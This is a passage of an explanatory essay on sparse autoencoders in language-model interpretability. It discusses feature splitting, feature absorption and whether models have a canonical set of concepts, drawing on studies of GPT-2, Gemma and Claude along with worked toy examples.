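# What feature splitting and feature absorption show about the granularity of concepts in language models

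## What would it mean for a language model's concepts to have a fixed level of detail?

Feature splitting and feature absorption occur in sparse autoencoders, tools that researchers use to sort a language model's internal activity into a long list of units. People label each unit, for example "mentions dogs" or "Korean text". In feature splitting, which often happens when researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same model, several narrower units replace one broad unit. In feature absorption, a general unit does not activate on some of its own cases because a more specific unit covers them. Both effects make it unclear whether the model has a definite list of concepts. If the list of units changes with the size of the autoencoder, the model may have no definite list of concepts, or it may have one and the autoencoder may simply have no natural size.

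### Activations as sums of directions

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. For each piece of the input, each layer of the network computes an activation, which is a vector of often thousands of numbers. The individual coordinates of an activation, called neurons, seldom have a single clear meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

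If neurons are the wrong units, directions may be better ones. That is the idea behind the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made popular. On this hypothesis each feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, has its own direction in the space of activations. An activation is then a sum of such directions:

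x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ

Here x is the activation, each a is the direction of one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in the current input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates the idea with a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon. The active features would include tennis, each player's name, an event in England and a decisive victory. Nearly all the other z's would be zero.

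The hypothesis has a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions of this kind, and a weak version, in which some are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to the strong version, including models that place the days of the week around a circle. Almost no finding could refute the weak version, so Lee and colleagues want every claim about linear representation tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset.

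An experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers first trained linear probes, simple classifiers fitted to activations with human labels, to detect black and white discs. These probes were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. The activations did represent the board, but they classified discs by whose they were rather than by colour.

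### More features than dimensions

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than its activations have dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were frequently active, a network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent about 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon.

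Features in superposition interfere with one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength t, a reading along its own direction gives t, and readings along the other two give −t/2. Setting negative readings to zero then gives the correct value for all three features. If all three are active with equal strength, their vectors cancel, and the activation is identical to that of an input with no active features. So superposition works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

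For anyone listing a model's features, this means that a layer's width does not show how many features it carries, and that a feature may contribute to an activation without being easy to read from it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, a condition on how the activation is built, from linear accessibility, a condition on the probe that reads it.

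### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network, which researchers train on activations collected from the language model. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list f of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices of weights, b and c are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, a unit of the autoencoder. Each latent has a column in D, which is a direction in activation space, and the decoder adds up these directions, each weighted by its latent's entry in f. Researchers can study the inputs on which a latent fires or the direction it adds. *Llama Scope* (2024) calls these the encoder view and the decoder view. The full set of latents is the dictionary.

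Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. In its simplest form the loss has two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error.

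Suppose that activations have two coordinates, one for blueness and one for squareness, and that a picture of a blue square produces x = (3, 4). One autoencoder has a "blue" latent with direction (1, 0) and a "square" latent with direction (0, 1). Its encoder outputs 3 and 4, and its decoder returns 3·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1) = (3, 4). The reconstruction error is zero and the penalty is λ(3 + 4) = 7λ. A second autoencoder represents the same picture with a single "blue square" latent with direction (0.6, 0.8). Its encoder outputs 0.6·3 + 0.8·4 = 5, and its decoder returns 5·(0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The error is again zero, but the penalty is 5λ. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first autoencoder and 0.5 for the second.

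Both copies are exact, so the losses differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the more specific latent. The result also depends on the coefficient λ. At λ = 10, the other autoencoder has a loss of 50 if it copies x exactly, but only 25, the squared length of x, if its latent stays inactive.

Researchers choose λ and the dictionary size, m, before training starts. Some designs replace λ with a fixed number of active latents per input, which researchers must also choose. Researchers usually measure the resulting sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of the small language model GPT-2, with sizes from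 768 to 98,304 latents and the same penalty throughout. They call the choice of size subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

### Latents and features

Researchers use the word "feature" carelessly. Bricken and colleagues use it for the units of their autoencoder. *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, defines a feature as the activation of a single latent. Under such a definition, anyone who trains a dictionary with a million working latents has found a million features, which leaves little room to ask whether the model has them.

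Leask and colleagues distinguish latents from the model's features, as do Shi and colleagues, who point out that a recovery method has to establish that the two match. Researchers choose the dictionary size m, but they don't know how many features the model has. Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, and Shi and colleagues cite its makers' warning that having 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

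Single dictionary latents can miss some of the information in a model's activations. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on chess transcripts, where the rules of the game supply a list of true board properties. On a scale from 0 to 1, linear probes recovered those properties with a score of 0.98, while single latents from the best dictionaries scored 0.48.

A probe can detect information in a model's activations that plays no part in the model's output. Lee and colleagues argue that to show the model uses the information, researchers have to change the representation and check that the output changes accordingly. Calling something one of the model's *concepts* usually implies that the model uses it, so finding a latent with a convincing label is not enough.

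### Canonical units

The hope behind much of this work was that a large enough dictionary would arrive at the model's real parts. Leask and colleagues give that hope a precise form. They call a set of units canonical if it has three properties:

- It is unique: there is one such set, with no rival versions.
- It is complete: no feature is missing from it.
- It is atomic: none of its members decomposes into simpler features.

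Their example extends the blue square to a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, describes any coloured shape with two active latents. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. Both dictionaries are complete, since both can rebuild every picture. The nine latents are not atomic, because "blue square" decomposes into "blue" and "square". If reconstruction is the only test, neither dictionary is unique.

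The example also shows that "finer" can mean either narrower or more elementary. The latent "blue square" is narrower than "blue" because it covers fewer pictures, but it is less elementary because it combines two simpler features. A larger dictionary can therefore produce narrower latents that are no more elementary.

An atomic feature can also have more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, allows for features that need two or more dimensions and do not break down into simpler parts. A circle representing the days of the week might be one such feature.

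Whether canonical units exist is an open question. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They were agnostic, though they thought some of their results suggested that models are composed of features. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain. Peng and colleagues are more hopeful. They prove that if a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis holds, and the features occur in rich enough combinations, then only one efficient dictionary reconstructs the activations exactly. They acknowledge that this result depends heavily on its assumptions.

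A language model's concepts would have a fixed level of detail if facts about the model, rather than the researcher's choices, determined which distinctions have their own features. Some features could still be broader than others. A model might have one feature for dogs and another for greyhounds, but none for greyhounds facing left. The level of detail would be fixed because the list of features would end at the same point no matter who studied the model.

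### Granularity and boundaries

Granularity is how finely a set of concepts divides its subject matter. A concept's boundary separates the cases that fall under the concept from those that do not. Granularity and boundaries vary independently, though they are easy to confuse.

The granularity of a classification is separate from where its boundaries lie and how sharp they are. A kennel club can divide "dog" into greyhounds, poodles, mongrels and so on, which makes the classification finer without changing which animals count as dogs. If a legislature decides that wolf–dog hybrids count as dogs for licensing purposes, the boundary moves but the number of categories stays the same. A boundary can also be blurred when the granularity is settled. Speakers of a language with exactly one word for red and one for orange may still disagree about which word fits a particular tomato.

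In a clean case of splitting, the narrower latents together cover exactly the inputs that the broad latent covered, so only the dictionary's granularity has changed. In absorption, a latent labelled "dog" might remain in the dictionary but fail to fire on greyhounds. This looks more like a change in which inputs the latent covers than a change in granularity, and it may not reflect any change in the model.

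Three claims therefore need separate names:

- *The tool claim*: no dictionary size is privileged.
- *The grain claim*: the model's representation has no privileged level of detail.
- *The boundary claim*: the categories that the model uses have no fixed boundaries.

The tool claim does not imply the grain claim. The network of coloured shapes is defined to have exactly six features, yet an autoencoder with nine latents achieves a lower loss than one with six, and nothing in the training procedure marks six as the right number. The grain claim does not imply the boundary claim either. A model could represent animals, dogs and greyhounds with no level more basic than another, and still draw a sharp boundary around each of these concepts. The boundary claim could also hold without the grain claim, if a model had a single fixed list of colours, each shading into the next.

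### The argument under test

The step from splitting and absorption to a conclusion about language models can be written as a short argument:

1. The latents of a sparse autoencoder change with its dictionary size.
2. The latents are the model's concepts.
3. So the model's concepts have no fixed grain or boundary.

Training a larger dictionary on a model does not change the model, so someone convinced that the model has one definite set of concepts can accept premise 1 and conclude that premise 2 is false. The observed change in latents is consistent with both readings, so deciding between them requires further evidence. The conclusion also combines the grain claim with the boundary claim, and a finding may support one without bearing on the other.

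Comparing dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same activations gives evidence about premise 1. It can show how many latents split, how many survive unchanged, and whether the changes stop once the dictionary is large enough. The most direct test of premise 2 uses artificial data, where the experimenter wrote the list of features and can check whether an autoencoder splits or absorbs them anyway. Another test is to change the loss while keeping the model the same, because a pattern that disappears under a different penalty is hard to attribute to the model.

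Probes, interventions and studies of the shape of activations can provide evidence about the conclusion without using the dictionary. The conclusion could be true even if premise 2 is false, because a model might lack fixed categories for reasons unrelated to autoencoders.

Research on human cognition bears on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Psychologists have given large batteries of tasks to the same people and found that the scores grouped differently from the constructs named in textbooks. They, too, had to ask how much of a grouping came from the mind and how much from the choice of tasks and statistical method.

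## What happens to features when the dictionary grows?

Bricken and colleagues were the first to describe feature splitting, in a 2023 study of a one-layer language model. They compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents for the same 512 neurons. Their main example was base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The smallest dictionary had one base64 latent, the next had three, and the largest had many more.

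In the smallest dictionary, one latent seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. (A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words.) In the middle dictionary, one latent fired mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and a third on base64 that encodes ASCII text, meaning ordinary readable characters. The third latent's pattern wasn't obvious. The researchers found it after noticing that the latent responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, and then decoding the other strings it fired on.

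The split between letters and digits matches a difference in the model's predictions. Both latents raise the probability of much the same next tokens, but the digit latent gives far less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. Two digits in a row would normally form one token, so a single-digit token is seldom followed by another digit. The smallest dictionary had no latent for this pattern.

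Other splits followed subject matter. The 512-latent dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which promoted continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the largest of the three dictionaries, a latent for machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and a latent for abstract algebra and topology promoted "quotient" and "subgroup". An autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on the model's output, so a match between the texts that activate a latent and the words it promotes is some evidence that the distinction belongs to the model.

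Bricken and colleagues also linked latents for technical writing across different dictionaries whenever two latents had similar enough activations on the tokens where one of them fired. Some latents had links to several in a larger dictionary, and some had links to several in a smaller one, so the links did not form the tree that would result if growth only divided latents into narrower ones.

### The conjecture of "true features"

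Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary had unlimited size. Many of these "true features" would cluster tightly in similar directions, because they have similar effects on the model's predictions. A small dictionary has too few latents for all of them, so it covers each cluster with one broad latent. On this view, a small dictionary summarises a large one, and the choice of size matters less than it seems to.

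The conjecture explains why some latents in the smallest dictionary fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These latents were puzzling because the model could produce the same effect without using this layer, by learning which token tends to follow which. Bricken and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had many "P" latents, which fired in different contexts and had different effects on the output. They concluded that the small dictionary had merged these into one.

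They also questioned their own picture, because some features might be continuous families of values, which no finite list of directions describes uniquely. If so, features would keep splitting as the dictionary grew, and there might be no correct number of features.

One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. In a compositional code, a network represents "the" in a physics text by activating one feature for "the" and another for physics. In a local code, it uses a single feature for the combination. Local codes are sparser, so the sparsity penalty might produce local latents even if the model uses a compositional code.

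Bricken and colleagues thought that the model itself used a local code to some extent. Two separate features add their effects on the next word, with one boosting words that follow "the" and the other boosting words common in physics. A dedicated feature can boost specifically the noun phrases that follow "the" in physics, which makes predictions sharper.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued instead that widening a dictionary can move its latents away from the model's features. Suppose that the model has separate features for "the", for mathematical prose and for topology. A narrow dictionary has room for the most common combination, "the" in mathematical prose. A wider one also has room for rarer combinations, such as "the" in mathematical prose about topology. The latents would become more specific, as Bricken and colleagues observed, but only by combining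 more of the model's features in each one.

Till added that latents for combinations of features can take the place of latents for simpler features. For example, a model might have two common features that often occur together and one rare feature, while the dictionary has three latents. The lowest loss may then come from one latent for the first common feature alone, one for the second alone and one for the pair, which leaves no latent for the rare feature. A fourth latent may not help, because the two common features can occur together in different proportions, and the new latent may represent another mixture of them.

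Mathematical work on the loss is also evidence against the conjecture as Bricken and colleagues stated it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the best possible dictionary under a standard loss. As this dictionary widens, it refines its categories until every direction along which some activation lies has its own latent. An unlimited dictionary would therefore return something close to a list of the data. The result describes the optimum at widths that Dorrell calls unrealistic, so it doesn't show what happens at the sizes researchers use. But it removes the reason to expect that making a dictionary larger is enough to recover the model's own list of features.

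### Latents with no ancestor

As dictionaries grow, latents can split, and new ones can appear. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes, but the researchers found nothing about earthquakes among the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary.

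"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested which concepts get a latent, using between 100 and 200 single-word names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each name, a language model described what each of the five most active latents fired on, and a human rater judged whether the description identified the concept. Elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned elements did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer names.

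A concept was more likely than not to have its own latent if its frequency was above a cut-off slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary were ever active, so its cut-off was slightly below one mention in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues would expect a dictionary to need about a billion working latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

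A missing latent is therefore weak evidence about what the model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The information may still be present in a combination of latents. In their example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

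The same dictionary can have eleven latents for San Francisco and none for a particular London borough. Its level of detail varies by subject and partly follows how often people write about each one. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether this effect of frequency comes from the language model or the autoencoder, because they trained both on similar text.

### Counting splits with a probe

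Most of these examples depend on someone looking at latents and judging that they belong together. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, devised a way to count splits using a property with a known answer: the first letter of a token. Their method, k-sparse probing, trains a linear probe that may use only k latents. It works as follows:

1. Train a probe on all the latents, with a penalty that drives most of its weights towards zero, and pick the k latents with the largest weights.
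2. Train a fresh probe on those k latents alone to detect, say, tokens that begin with L.
3. Record its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the probe finds most of the right tokens and raises few false alarms.
4. Increase k by one and repeat. If the score jumps by more than 0.03, count a split.

In one Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents, the probe's score for the letter L rose markedly when it could use two latents instead of one. One latent responded to tokens that begin with a lowercase "l", and the other to tokens that begin with a capital "L". For N, the probe scored nearly as well with one latent as with two.

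A made-up example shows how such a jump arises. Suppose 85% of the tokens beginning with L start with a lowercase "l". A latent that fires on exactly those tokens has no false positives but misses the other 15%, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.85 / 1.85, or about 0.92. Adding a second latent that fires on exactly the uppercase tokens raises the combined score to 1, a jump of 0.08. The jumps that Chanin and colleagues identified as splits were between 0.05 and 0.1, and they set the cut-off of 0.03 after inspecting such cases.

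In Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, splits were more frequent when the dictionary was sparser, with fewer latents active at once (a lower L0). Granularity therefore depends on sparsity as well as dictionary size. Two researchers who use dictionaries of the same size can still get different numbers of "L" latents if they choose different values of L0.

The method only works for properties that people can label in advance, and it is applied to one dictionary at a time. It shows that two latents together detect L, but not that a smaller dictionary would have detected L with one. Chanin and colleagues don't regard a split by upper and lower case as a problem, since both halves are easy to recognise. They worry more about absorption, in which the general latent misses scattered cases that follow no such rule.

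Some splits follow no rule that a person can identify. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) compared dictionaries for GPT-2 with dictionaries they built from human labels, on a task in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. They found that two-valued features split into many smaller latents that were harder to interpret. A two-valued feature has no subtypes of its own, so it is hard to see these latents as a more detailed account of it. Shi and colleagues take such findings as a reason to test whether the split latents have distinct causal roles.

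### Moving latents between dictionaries

The San Francisco and earthquake examples suggest that a larger dictionary contains both narrower versions of old latents and new ones. Leask and colleagues developed a technique called stitching to distinguish the two. An autoencoder's reconstruction is a sum with one term for each active latent, so researchers can take a latent from a large dictionary and add its term to a small dictionary's sum. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent has added information the small dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the small dictionary already had that information, and the sum now counts it twice.

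They applied this to their eight GPT-2 dictionaries. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. It is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one. They called the latent *novel* if the similarity was below 0.7 and a *reconstruction* latent otherwise.

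Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel by this rule relative to the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. Chance differences between training runs explain little of this novelty. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold, versus 57% in the comparison above.

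The error could also fall because adding latents raises the number active at once, and a less sparse reconstruction usually has a smaller error. To check this, Leask and colleagues compared the two dictionaries' errors on inputs where a novel latent was active. One such latent fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher than on other inputs, while the smaller dictionary's was 0.59 higher. So the smaller dictionary did especially badly on the inputs for which it had no latent. The pattern was similar when averaged over all 657 novel latents.

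Novel latents show that some of a small dictionary's error comes from information it leaves out. This rules out the simplest version of the summary view, in which a small dictionary has a broad latent for everything a large one covers and adding narrower latents only duplicates information. The small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, in the sense used to define canonical units. This does not settle whether any larger dictionary is complete, but in the GPT-2 series the error was still falling at the last step, from 1.21 at 49,152 latents to 1.14 at 98,304.

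Adding reconstruction latents to the small dictionary duplicates what is already there, so Leask and colleagues replaced existing latents with them instead. They linked every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, whose similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped whole groups of linked latents, removing the old ones as they added the new. A swap made on its own generally raised the error a little but almost always reduced the number of active latents. These latents therefore mainly provide a sparser description of information that the small dictionary already had.

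The researchers could turn one dictionary into the next in small steps, from 768 latents up to 12,288, by adding the novel latents and then making the swaps. The same procedure worked on two Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but only after they lowered the similarity threshold to 0.4. A latent with a similarity of 0.5 to its nearest neighbour would count as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction latent in Gemma. They chose both thresholds by looking at the data, so the exact share of novel latents deserves less weight than the finding that both kinds exist.

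### Blue squares again

Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller dictionary. Ordinary splitting doesn't predict this, since a narrower version of one latent should resemble only that latent. Leask and colleagues suspected that the larger dictionary had combined existing latents, and they used the network of three colours and three shapes to show how.

Suppose that the six feature directions are at right angles to one another and that every picture has one colour and one shape, each with strength 1. The small dictionary has the six basic latents, and the large one has the nine combined latents. The direction of "blue square" lies halfway between "blue" and "square":

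blue square = (blue + square) / √2

The "blue square" latent has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with both "blue" and "square". This is just above the threshold of 0.7, so stitching links it to both. "Blue circle" is also linked to "blue", and "red square" to "square". Shared links like these connect all fifteen latents into a single group, so the only possible swap replaces all six old latents with all nine new ones.

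The reconstruction stays exact after the swap, and only the sparsity penalty falls. The larger dictionary contains no new information, because the smaller one could already distinguish all the pictures.

Anyone who compared only the labels would probably call this splitting, because "blue" seems to have divided into blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles. But "square" also seems to have divided into red, green and blue squares, so "blue square" descends from both "blue" and "square". Bricken and colleagues found this pattern of splits and merges among their latents for technical writing. For example, a latent for "the" in physics could descend from a latent for "the" and another for physics.

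Composition should also increase with dictionary size because representing combinations takes more latents. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary needs six latents to represent them separately and nine to represent every combination. With ten of each, it needs 20 and 100. A small dictionary therefore has room for few combinations, while a large one can have latents for the most common.

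The threshold can misclassify combinations of three or more parts. If the pictures also come in three sizes, there are nine basic features and 27 combinations. The direction of "large blue square" has a similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each of its three parts. This is below the threshold, so it would be classed as novel even though it carries no new information. Adding it to the basic dictionary would raise the error, revealing the mistake. In the GPT-2 comparison, latents below the threshold tended to lower the error, so such combinations can't make up most of the novel group, but they may make up some of it.

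A larger dictionary can therefore refine a latent, add one for something the smaller dictionary missed, or combine latents that the smaller one already had. "Finer" describes the base64 latents, but the earthquake latents extend the dictionary to a new subject. The "blue square" latent is narrower than "blue" but less elementary. It is usually hard to tell from a label which of these has happened. For example, "the" in topology could be a refinement of a real feature or a combination of two.

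Refinement and combination also have different practical effects. Finding every blue picture takes one latent in the six-latent dictionary but three in the larger one. Leask and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2, measuring how well the single best latent at each dictionary size predicted known properties of text, such as the sentiment of a product review or the language of a passage. Across eight datasets, accuracy neither rose nor fell consistently with dictionary size, and the pattern varied by dataset.

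### Taking latents apart

If large dictionaries contain combinations, we should be able to recover the parts. Each of the nine directions for coloured shapes is the sum of two directions from a set of six, so a second autoencoder with six units could rebuild each one with two units active. Leask and colleagues built this kind of second autoencoder for GPT-2 and called it a meta-SAE, which trains on another autoencoder's decoder directions instead of a model's activations.

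The meta-SAE had 2,304 units, called meta-latents, and was trained on the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary. It used about four meta-latents, on average, to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposed into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words that start with R. The meta-latents for the Android operating system included ones for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

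To check that these decompositions carried information, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, the descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from a list of five. It was right for 73% of a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly lenient because the four wrong answers described random latents, so most were probably about something quite different. GPT-4o-mini had also written the meta-latents' descriptions, based on the latents on which they were active, including the one being tested.

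The meta-SAE's decompositions explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The unexplained part of the Einstein direction might be noise, further parts that 2,304 meta-latents couldn't capture, or something specific to Einstein that has no parts. The latent would be simply a combination of parts only in the first two cases.

The meta-latents had directions similar to those of an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary dictionary of similar size and retrained the encoder, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. This supports the idea that latents in large dictionaries are largely combinations of latents in small ones. It also means there is no special reason to consider the meta-latents atomic, since they resemble the latents of a smaller ordinary autoencoder, and a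 smaller meta-SAE might well decompose them in turn.

How far latents decompose also depends on the training method. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied meta-SAEs to standard dictionaries and to Matryoshka dictionaries, which are designed to discourage composite latents. At the largest size, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the standard dictionary's directions and 42% in the Matryoshka dictionary's. The shared structure increased with size in the standard dictionaries, as expected from the argument about combinations, but stayed roughly constant in the Matryoshka dictionaries.

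Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Leask and colleagues studied only GPT-2 and the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and their meta-SAE used a single GPT-2 dictionary. They note that they did not test dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Even a perfect decomposition would not show whether the model computes with the parts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a reason for caution about units that merely look meaningful. It compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some components kept their random starting values. When a probe could use the five best latents for a concept, the best partly random versions scored only 3.0 to 7.9% below the trained ones. Versions with random encoders, in which training did not affect when each latent fired, remained competitive.

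A meta-SAE could also rebuild much of an Einstein feature from other features even if the model never assembled it from them. Bricken and colleagues suggested that features with similar effects on the output have similar directions. If so, a single, indivisible Einstein feature would lie close to the features for scientists, Germany and famous people, because it would promote many of the same words. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, designed a training method that penalises latents that are easy to decompose, but he grants that Einstein may still warrant a separate latent.

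Intervening on the model can help distinguish the two possibilities. If the model represents Einstein as a sum of parts, removing the "German" part from its activations should change what it outputs about his nationality but not what it outputs about his physics. If it has one feature for Einstein, the same change should damage the whole representation, and the model might make mistakes about both his nationality and his physics.

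## Why does a general feature fall silent on some of its own cases?

Absorption is hard to notice because the general latent stays in the dictionary and its strongest examples still fit its label. When the general latent fails to fire on one of its own cases, a more specific latent fires instead and carries the general information along with its own.

Chanin and colleagues found the effect with the same first-letter task they used to count splits. They gave the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 a few solved examples, such as "tartan" with the letter T and "mirth" with the letter M, followed by a new word. They then looked at which latents fired on that word.

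### The missing "short"

In one Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of the model, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe on the same activation correctly identifies its first letter. Latent 1085 fires instead. It responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", so most people would label it "short" and not connect it with spelling.

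Chanin and colleagues checked whether latent 1085 supplied the missing letter:

1. They compared the latents' directions with the probe's direction for "starts with S". Latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's.
2. They compared strengths. Latent 1085 fired on "short" at about five times the strength of latent 6510. Five times the strength at a fifth of the alignment adds about the same amount of the S direction.
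3. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for S fell, relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6. Removing any other latent lowered it by well under 0.5.
4. They removed the S direction from latent 1085, kept the rest of its direction, and set the latent to zero again. This time there was no significant effect.

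The model's answer therefore depended on the part of latent 1085 that points in the S direction, not on whatever else the latent represents about "short". In Chanin and colleagues' terms, latent 1085 has absorbed "starts with S" for this word. A researcher who used latent 6510 to find words that start with S would miss "short", and couldn't tell from the latent's strongest examples that this would happen.

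### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues trace absorption to the sparsity penalty. Absorption arises when two features form a hierarchy, in which the child feature occurs only when the parent feature does. For example, "short" is a child of "starts with S" because every instance of "short" begins with S.

Suppose the parent is active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, and the child is never active without the parent. Their directions, p and c, are at right angles, and each has strength 1 when active. Then 20% of inputs contain p alone, 5% contain p + c, and 75% contain neither.

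A dictionary with two latents can represent these inputs in two ways. In the separate solution, one latent has direction p and the other has direction c. In the absorbed solution, the parent latent still has direction p but fires only when the child is absent, and the other has direction p + c. Both solutions reconstruct every input exactly.

| Input | Share of inputs | Separate solution | Absorbed solution |
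|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | parent latent at 1 | parent latent at 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | parent latent at 1, child latent at 1 | combined latent at 1.414 |
| Neither | 75% | none | none |
| Average number of active latents | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average total activity | | 0.30 | 0.271 |

The average number of active latents falls from 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Total activity, which the simplest sparsity penalty penalizes, falls by less. The vector p + c has length √2, so a latent whose direction has length 1 must fire at √2, or about 1.414, to reproduce it. Average total activity is then 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.414 = 0.271, about 10% below the separate solution's 0.30.

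The blue square latent reduced activity in the same way, but blue and square also occur apart, so representing every combination took extra latents. In a hierarchy, the child feature never occurs without its parent, so the combined latent can replace the child latent without adding to the dictionary. Absorption can therefore lower the loss even when the dictionary has exactly as many latents as features.

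### The proof and the toy experiment

Chanin and colleagues prove that the loss falls steadily on the way from the separate solution to the absorbed one. They describe the intermediate steps with a number δ, which runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. The encoder computes the two latents' activations by comparing the input with these directions:

parent latent: p − δc

child latent: c

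The decoder then adds these directions, each weighted by its latent's activation:

parent latent: p

child latent: c + δp

If the input is p alone, the parent latent fires at 1, the child latent stays at 0, and the reconstruction is p. If the input is p + c, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + c + δp = p + c. Both reconstructions are exact for every value of δ.

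Let q be the share of inputs with both features and r the share with the parent alone. The average total activity is

q(2 − δ) + r

and it falls by q for each unit of δ. With q = 0.05 and r = 0.20, it goes from 0.30 to 0.25. The end point is lower than 0.271 because the proof lets the child latent's decoder direction grow longer than 1. Many autoencoders fix that length, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations. With a fixed length, the child latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²), and the average becomes

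q(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + r

This also falls continuously as δ increases from 0 to 1, ending at 0.271, so the conclusion does not depend on the shortcut.

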